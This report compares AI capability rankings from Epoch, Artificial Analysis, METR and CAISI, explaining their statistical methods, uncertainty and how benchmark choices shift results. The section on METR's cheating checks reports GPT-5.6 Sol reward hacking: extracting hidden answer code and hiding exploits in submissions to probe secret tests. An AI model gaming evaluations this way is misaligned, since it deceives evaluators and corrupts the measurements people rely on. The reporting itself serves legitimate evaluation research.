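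The scores of models that took two benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1, and a model that took both scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. By the formula, the second test is 10 points harder. Model A takes only the first test and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above that test's difficulty. Model B takes only the second and scores 50%, which puts it at that test's difficulty. That is also 10 points above the first test's difficulty, so A and B rank equally even though they took different tests.

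If the linking model is unusually bad at the kind of work in the second test, that test will look harder than it is and B will be rated too highly. With many linking models, such errors tend to cancel unless most of the models share the same weakness.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The published score is the average of that range, with a 90% interval around it. A model needs at least four results between 10% and 90% to get a score. The zero point and the units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a 2-point lead equals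 about seven weeks of progress.

Some of the data come from Epoch's own tests, and the rest from public leaderboards and developers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the outside results often used different scaffolds for different models. Developers may also publish only their best results. The formula can allow for a missing score on a hard test, but not for a score that a developer left out because it was bad. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch's own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias because their results are published whether good or bad.

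The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two would nearly double its influence. They think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. It also excludes Elo-style ratings, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Google DeepMind, which has models in the ranking, paid for the study, and two of the study's five authors work there. The code is public, and the top model in the original ranking came from OpenAI.

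### The weighted average at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis runs the same set of tests on the models in its Intelligence Index, so it can simply take a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists these components for version 5.0, which dates from October 27, 2026:

| Category | Test | Kind of work | Tasks | Attempts | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many files | 91 | 1 | 15 |
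| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 657 | 1 | 5 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes fit to merge | 132 | 3 | 15 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Varied tasks in a terminal | 66 | 3 | 10 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks in a terminal | 70 | 3 | 15 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10 |
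| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 15 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

Five of the nine tests, with 60% of the weight, require multi-step work with tools. The other four consist mainly of questions, though models can run code on the physics problems. A model can therefore rise in this index without becoming a better agent. For example, 5% of the weight is for a low rate of false answers on AA-Omniscience, which a model can improve by declining to answer more often instead of guessing.

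Tests with private tasks or answers also make up 60% of the weight, though they are a different set of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it raised this share, from 20% in version 4.1 and 40% in version 4.2, to make the index harder to game. As with other private benchmarks, outsiders cannot check these tests for faults. The company's own AA-Briefcase, one of the three most heavily weighted tests of agentic work, has 91 tasks from only four projects.

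The Coding Agent Index is closer to a pure measure of agentic capability. It ranks systems, such as Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, by their average score on three equally weighted tests: FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which the agent answers questions about how a codebase works. Each system makes three attempts at each of 322 tasks. An attempt that ends in a safety refusal scores zero, so Artificial Analysis also reports how often this happens. Refusals on 2% of attempts can lower a system's score by at most 2 points.

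This index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. Its code-writing test changed from a subset of SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE, then to FrontierCode 1.1 and later FrontierCode 2.0. Terminal-Bench went from version 2.0 to 2.1, then to 4.0 and 4.1. SWE-Atlas-QnA is the only original test left, and its grading rules have changed several times. Replacing saturated tests keeps the index useful for comparing current models, but scores from May and November measure different things.

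### GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.1

These were the standings soon after OpenAI released Astra in September:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 | 2 |
| Epoch, software engineering only | 164 | 167 | −3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 66 | −5 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67 | 70 | −3 |

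The Epoch figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the others come from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The second article's headline describes Astra as equal in coding to Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, so Astra and Fable 5.1 were not level on either of Artificial Analysis' indices.

The second row is one of Epoch's domain scores. Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its software engineering results alone. Under the interpretation in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Astra's 164 means that it does as well on software benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 164. A model needs results on only two benchmarks in a domain to get a domain score, so these scores can be much noisier than the general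 one.

Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, which probably explains most of the disagreement between the two organisations. Mathematics has a large influence on Epoch's index, while the Artificial Analysis index of early September gave more weight to other kinds of work. On coding, where the two organisations measure more similar things, both had Fable 5.1 ahead by 3 points.

Neither of these broader measures supported OpenAI's launch claim that Astra was state of the art in software engineering, though the claim may have been true of particular tests.

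### How new weights reverse an order

In a weighted average, the order of two models can depend entirely on the weights. Suppose model A scores 70 in coding and 50 in science, and model B scores 60 and 62. With equal weights, B leads by 61 to 60. If coding counts for 60%, A leads by 62 to 60.8. For any coding weight *w*,

$$\text{A's lead}=10w-12(1-w)=22w-12$$

so A is ahead whenever coding counts for more than about 55% of the total. Nothing about either model has changed. If A were better in both subjects, no choice of weights could put B ahead.

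For example, Astra's rank on the Artificial Analysis index changed within a day when the company revised the index. On September 3, Astra had the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On September 4, the company released version 4.2, which dropped a saturated science test, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and gave private tests more weight. Astra was now 4 points ahead of Sol and ahead of every Meta model. It did better than Sol on both added tests, by about 85 rating points on AA-Briefcase and 5 percentage points on GDP.pdf.

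Fable 5.1 still led in version 4.2 but fell behind Astra in version 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58, Astra second with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol third with 55, so Fable 5.1 has 55 at most. Version 5 removed SciCode, GDPval-AA (which grades professional work) and a test of reading long documents. Astra had done worse than its predecessor on all three. Version 5 also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions. Fable 5.1 had led Astra by almost 8 points on the original exam in OpenAI's figures, but Astra leads by 64% to 60% on the new one. Different test settings may explain part of this reversal.

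The same revision put an Anthropic model first, and Artificial Analysis had already said that it was moving to harder and more private tests, so the revision doesn't show that it chose the tests to help OpenAI. But a reader who saw only one version would have learned which model was better on that month's tests, and could easily have mistaken that for a more general result.

The revision also widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had yet to release the weights. Opus 5.5 beats Kimi by 31 points on HLE-Diamond and by 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Those tests count for 10% and 15% of the index, so together they account for almost 7 of the 12 points.

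### Why a model's Epoch score changes after release

Epoch's scores also change, even when nobody retests the model. In September, Astra's score was 166 and Fable 5.1's was 164. By October 23, they had risen to 169 and 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Astra's score was still 169 on November 11.

This is because Epoch estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together. A new result for another model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which changes the scores of all the models that took it. New results for Astra and Fable 5.1 themselves would affect their scores more directly.

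The two fixed points can also stretch the scale. If new data bring the estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 closer together, Epoch still has to place them 20 points apart, so every model above GPT-5 moves up in proportion to its distance from 150. Astra went from 16 points above GPT-5 to 19, and Fable 5.1 from 14 to 16. Allowing for rounding, a single stretch could explain both changes, but so could new test results.

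Epoch introduced the Bayesian method in November, after the scores had risen, so it can't have caused the rise. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same update, so comparing Astra's September score with another model's November score would be a mistake, although both are on "the ECI".

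### The standings in autumn 2026

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index, October 23 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, October 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 55 or less |

Newer models soon overtook these. On October 29, *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (Linford, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 59. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and set an Epoch record of 174, 5 points above Astra, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it later that month, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names these two as the top models on the Epoch index.

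Epoch's intervals for single models are wide. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with an interval of 159.0 to 164.9. With intervals this wide, most neighbouring models look indistinguishable. Epoch's new method also lets it compare two models directly, which can give much clearer results. Epoch estimates a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1.

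If each score had an interval about 6 points wide and the errors were independent, a 3-point lead would normally justify a probability of about 88%, not 99%. But the errors are probably not independent, because a mistake in estimating how far today's models are above GPT-5 would raise or lower all of their scores together. That shared uncertainty widens each interval without affecting the order. Similarly, on OWE-Bench, Fable 5.2 and Astra had overlapping intervals but a clear difference in the paired comparison.

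The 99% depends on Epoch's formula and choice of benchmarks. It means Astra is almost certainly ahead on the general ability these tests measure. Fable 5.1 could still be the better coding agent, as the September domain scores suggested.

For the Artificial Analysis index, the numbers of tasks give a rough idea of the uncertainty. Suppose that the difference between two models' average results on a task has a standard deviation of 0.4, where 0 means that a model always fails and 1 that it always passes. Four tests with few tasks and large weights are Terminal-Bench, Terminal-Bench-Science, the physics problems and FrontierCode. The standard error that they contribute to the difference between two index scores is

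$$0.4\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{66}+\frac{0.15^2}{70}+\frac{0.10^2}{40}+\frac{0.15^2}{132}}\approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points, which makes a 95% interval of about 2.3 points either side of the lead, before counting the other five tests. On that estimate, the order of Carbon, Opus 5.5 and Astra, at 59, 58 and 57, is undecided. Argon's deficit of 8 points to Opus 5.5 is too large to be chance.

The effort setting changes scores by much more than any of these leads. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its maximum setting and 35 at its lowest, and the maximum costs about ten times as much per task. GPT-6.1 Sol comes within 4 points of Opus 5.5 at an eighth of the cost. A buyer with a fixed budget might therefore rank the models differently from an index based on their best scores.

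### One general ability or several?

A single number is most useful if one underlying ability explains most of the differences between models. Ho and colleagues accept that assuming this is a simplification, but find that it works well. On average, their formula explains 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

They also tested how well the index predicts the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need. They had not used this measure to build the index. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, whereas the median single benchmark explained 62%. This is good evidence that general benchmarks help predict how models perform as agents. SWE-bench Verified tests agents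 directly, but it predicted task length worse than using no benchmark at all, perhaps because few models had results on both measures.

The argument for more than one ability is based on the formula's prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the developers specialise in different things.

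Greg Burnham of Epoch named the pattern "Claudiness" in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which Ho and colleagues summarise. He used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmarks that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible, then a second combination uncorrelated with the first. Two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to Epoch's general score, and the second, Claudiness, represented strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

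Both findings can be true, because how much the general factor matters depends on which models are compared. Ho and colleagues' data run from models of early 2023 or before to GPT-5. Over that range, newer models are better at almost everything, so one number explains much of the difference between models. Models released in the same month are close in general ability, so their specialities account for more of the difference between them. In September, Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering were 6 points apart, three times its overall lead over Fable 5.1.

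The results are similar on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers only agentic tasks. Agents that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at another, with many exceptions. Hardy and colleagues' variance estimates imply a correlation of about 0.69 between models' abilities on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, after removing the effects of scaffolds and chance.

Adding a second dimension for agentic skill would not be enough to capture how models differ as agents. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, five different models lead the five agentic tests: Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AA-Briefcase, Gemini 4 Argon on AutomationBench, Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode, Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench and Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science. Some of these leads are small enough to be chance, but Kimi's results are harder to explain that way. It leads Terminal-Bench with 67% but scores 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science,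 29 points behind Astra. Both benchmarks put an agent in a terminal and grade its work by running tests, so agentic skill seems to depend on the subject as well as on the ability to use tools.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes two other objections. The first is that the distances on Epoch's scale come from the assumptions of the statistical model, as they do for IQ. Epoch says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This objection matters more for claims about the speed of progress than for rankings, since stretching part of a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it. The second is that a tendency to score well on benchmarks is a distorted reflection of general capability. This applies to rankings too if developers train their models for the kinds of test that the index includes, which Epoch admits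 can inflate some models' scores.

### Epoch's reviews of benchmark quality

An index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. In October 2026 Epoch began to publish Benchmark Reviews, which grade a benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In the round that Mantell and Stewart describe, Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed and could not reach a verdict on four. Epoch's own tests have had problems too. Stewart reports that Astra found a way to break Epoch's board game benchmark.

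Broken tasks are especially harmful at the top of a ranking, because Epoch's formula assumes that a strong enough model will score 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, two models that are 20 and 30 points above its difficulty should score 88% and 95%. If a quarter of the tasks are impossible to pass honestly, roughly the share that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, the models score 66% and 71%. With the same difficulty and slope, the formula gives estimates of about 7 and 9 points above the difficulty for those scores, which shrinks a true gap of 10 points to about 2.5.

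The weaker model could then match the stronger model on this benchmark if it had memorized the answers to about 5% of the tasks. In the real index, the other benchmarks would dilute the error and Epoch's estimates of difficulty and slope would adjust to the low scores, but neither would restore the lost difference between the two models.

Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the index to a selected set of benchmarks, or giving more weight to the reliable ones. Epoch's reviews could be used to select them, but Epoch verified only one of eight benchmarks in that round, so using only verified benchmarks might leave too few results to link the models.

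## METR and CAISI: test suites run by outside evaluators

Epoch's index relies partly on tests that other people wrote and ran. METR and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have more control over their results, because each assembles its own test suite, keeps some of the tasks private and runs the models itself. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, also organised the maintainers' review of SWE-bench patches. CAISI, part of NIST, is the US government's AI testing centre. METR describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, and CAISI estimates how many months Chinese models are behind American ones.

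### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on such tasks.

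METR first needs to know how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to make timed attempts, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

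METR chooses the scaffold after trying the model on a separate set of practice tasks. The model then attempts each of the suite's 228 tasks about six to eight times, and a program grades each attempt as a pass or a fail.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. METR (2026) gives the formula for a task of length *t*:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

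Fitting the curve gives each model a horizon *h*, the task length *t* at which the formula gives 50%, and a slope *β*, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts that Opus passes 81% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), and the two horizons can rank models differently. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.5, and model B has 8 hours and a slope of 0.8. A's 80% horizon is then 45 minutes, compared with 85 minutes for B. Some such reversals are probably noise, because when METR tested various curves on tasks left out of the fit, a single slope shared by all models predicted best, and with a shared slope the two rankings always agree.

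### Which models the intervals separate

METR updated its time-horizon chart on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Estimates for earlier models show how uncertain such figures are. The Opus 4.6 estimate comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR, and the others come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

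| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours | 1.0–2.8 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |

GPT-4 is clearly below all the others. The other six models form 15 pairs, and the intervals clearly separate only five of them. Opus 4.6 is above o3, Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet, and both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are above 3.7 Sonnet. None of the six is clearly above the next one down, so the intervals don't show whether Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was a better agent than OpenAI's GPT-5. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the recent rate of doubling.

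As with Epoch's scores, overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal. METR calculates each model's interval separately, by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts. But a harder set of tasks would lower every model's horizon, so some of the uncertainty in each interval is shared and matters less when comparing models.

METR switched its testing software from Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new one, and the two intervals overlapped widely. But when METR compared the scores task by task, the difference was statistically significant for both GPT-4o and o3. A paired comparison between two models could likewise detect differences that don't show in the table.

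How far one model led another also depended on the software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 1.3 times o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times o3's in Inspect, although chance may explain part of the difference.

### When models outrun the longest tasks

A time horizon is most reliable when the suite has many shorter tasks and many longer ones. Of the 228 tasks, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

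When a model's time horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, and failing easy tasks can raise it. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has too few long tasks to correct this.

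Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the estimates for recent models by up to 35%. A mistake in METR's own curve fitting had also raised some of these estimates. METR corrected it in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. The table's figures for Opus 4.5 and the models below it predate the correction, so the table may slightly understate Opus 4.6's lead.

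*How to game the METR plot* raised the problem of small task samples when models' time horizons were much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The critique counts just 14 tasks behind such estimates and argues against using the estimates to judge individual models or to compare the United States with China.

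Errors in the human times affect a ranking less, because every model faces the same tasks. METR estimates that 80% of the expert guesses are within a factor of four of the true time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single model's horizon.

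Ratios between horizons are also misleading. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How METR counts cheating runs

Before publishing a horizon, METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to search the runs for reward hacking. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the grade. METR (2026) wrote that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol "depends heavily" on this decision. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid exploits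 in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests.

An invented example shows why the effect is so large. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. Four succeed without cheating, three succeed by cheating and three fail. The success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops the cheating runs and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes. A curve with a slope of 0.6 through each of these points gives a horizon of 4, 13 or 33 hours, respectively.

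Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, as it can in Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8. METR also suspects that the scaffold's instructions affect how often models cheat. Two models with the same ability could therefore get different horizons because one cheated more under METR's instructions.

### What METR advises against

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize models that matter for assessing the risks of autonomous AI. In summer 2026, the chart still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

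The horizons also come from a narrow range of tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions and can be graded automatically. METR expects horizons for other work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. Within the suite, results vary widely even among tasks of similar length. On tasks of about two hours, its estimated horizon at the time, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Another model with the same horizon could pass a different third.

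The November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are important limits on what agents can do, but a test that every model fails can't be used to rank them.

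METR's pre-release work is an even weaker basis for a ranking. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR discloses both arrangements, but they give the developers some influence over what readers learn.

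### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has repeatedly found Chinese models behind American ones. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI later judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but NIST called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

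CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives these results, in per cent:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
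| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

The first three benchmarks test agents. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the agent rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 hard security challenges from a university platform. CAISI ran all the models in Inspect's standard ReAct scaffold with equal token budgets, but this setup may still suit some models better than others.

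CAISI combines the results with a simpler version of the formula behind Epoch's index. It estimates a difficulty for each task instead of each benchmark, and uses the same slope for every task. It then converts the models' capabilities to an Elo-style scale on which each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, Opus 4.6 scores 999, DeepSeek V4 scores 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scores 749. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 and GPT-5.4 mini are roughly tied, given their margins of error of 28 and 46 points.

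The lag is the number of months since the best American models had the same capability. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. In that time the leading American model's score rose by roughly 460 points, or 57 a month, so V4's margin of 28 points equals only about two weeks. The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated lag much more.

### Do public benchmarks flatter DeepSeek?

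DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, and nothing in its report suggests that DeepSeek's figures were false. The six-month difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's results comes mainly from their choice of tests.

In CAISI's table, V4 is on average 0.7 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on six benchmarks and 16 points behind on the other three, PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are the two held-out tests. Their tasks are not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained on them. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained V4 on public benchmarks or very similar material.

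But OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, also falls further behind Opus 4.6 on the harder tests, by almost as much as DeepSeek's V4 does. It trails Opus by 2.3 points on the six familiar tests and by 16.5 on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the two harder tests for which it has a score. V4 trails Opus by 15 points on the same two. V4 also does badly on the security challenges, which come from an existing platform and are not among CAISI's held-out tests.

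A simpler explanation is that many familiar tests are nearly saturated or test textbook knowledge, while long agentic tasks separate strong models from weaker ones. Contamination may still contribute. V4 trails Opus by 16 points on PortBench but by only 5 on SWE-bench Verified, which CAISI still used two months after OpenAI abandoned it. The results support the claim that popular benchmarks overstate V4's ability, but they are weak evidence that the benchmarks do this for Chinese developers' models in particular.

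CAISI's weights increase the measured gap too. It gives each domain equal weight, although cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in this table. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 4.8 points in a plain average of the nine results, and by 7.7 points if the results are averaged within each domain first. CAISI committed to the suite before seeing the results, so it didn't choose the tests to produce a large gap, but another equally sensible suite would have given a different estimate of the gap in months.

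### The gap in cybersecurity

Epoch reached a similar estimate with other data. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. Mantell and Stewart therefore put open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones, but they warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. CAISI's estimate is not strictly comparable, since it covers five domains and dates from the spring, but both organisations found a gap of more than half a year using different methods. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a wider range of 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

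Individual cybersecurity tests have given much less consistent results. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, requires an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

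InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome in ExploitBench, while the American models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 scenarios. It also reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the strongest American models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

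In December, AISI tested the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on new simulated networks and found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic had released newer models by then, so this doesn't put Kimi level with the frontier. Still, a Chinese developer had matched a tightly controlled American model less than five months after the July assessment, which shows that a lag measured on one model can go out of date quickly.

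### A government that ranks foreign rivals

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and may have an interest in finding American models ahead. The Kimi K3 assessment came out in a week when President Trump was under pressure over the success of cheaper Chinese models, according to CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the assessment publicly. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used it to argue that the panic over Kimi should stop and that light regulation was working. The assessment covered only cybersecurity, which is too narrow to support a claim about AI leadership in general.

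In the introduction to its translation of the think tank's report, the Chinese outlet Huxiu told readers that the report takes an American point of view and does not represent objective fact. It described the talk of security threats as a way to lobby for action against China. The same suspicion could apply to CAISI, whose 2025 report combined performance measurements with warnings about censorship and national security.

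The V4 evaluation gives some reason to trust the measurements. CAISI published the mathematics and science results on which V4 beat Opus 4.6. It also found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, even though it had criticised DeepSeek on cost in its 2025 report. Epoch, which has no government role, found a similar lag, and Britain's institute reported the strong result for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Political interest could more easily affect which models CAISI tests, which skills it emphasises and how officials present the findings than the measurements themselves. Outsiders would also find the Kimi K3 comparison hard to check, because the assessment doesn't name the American models.

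### What private tasks gain and lose

About 85% of METR's tasks are private. When METR removed the public ones, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

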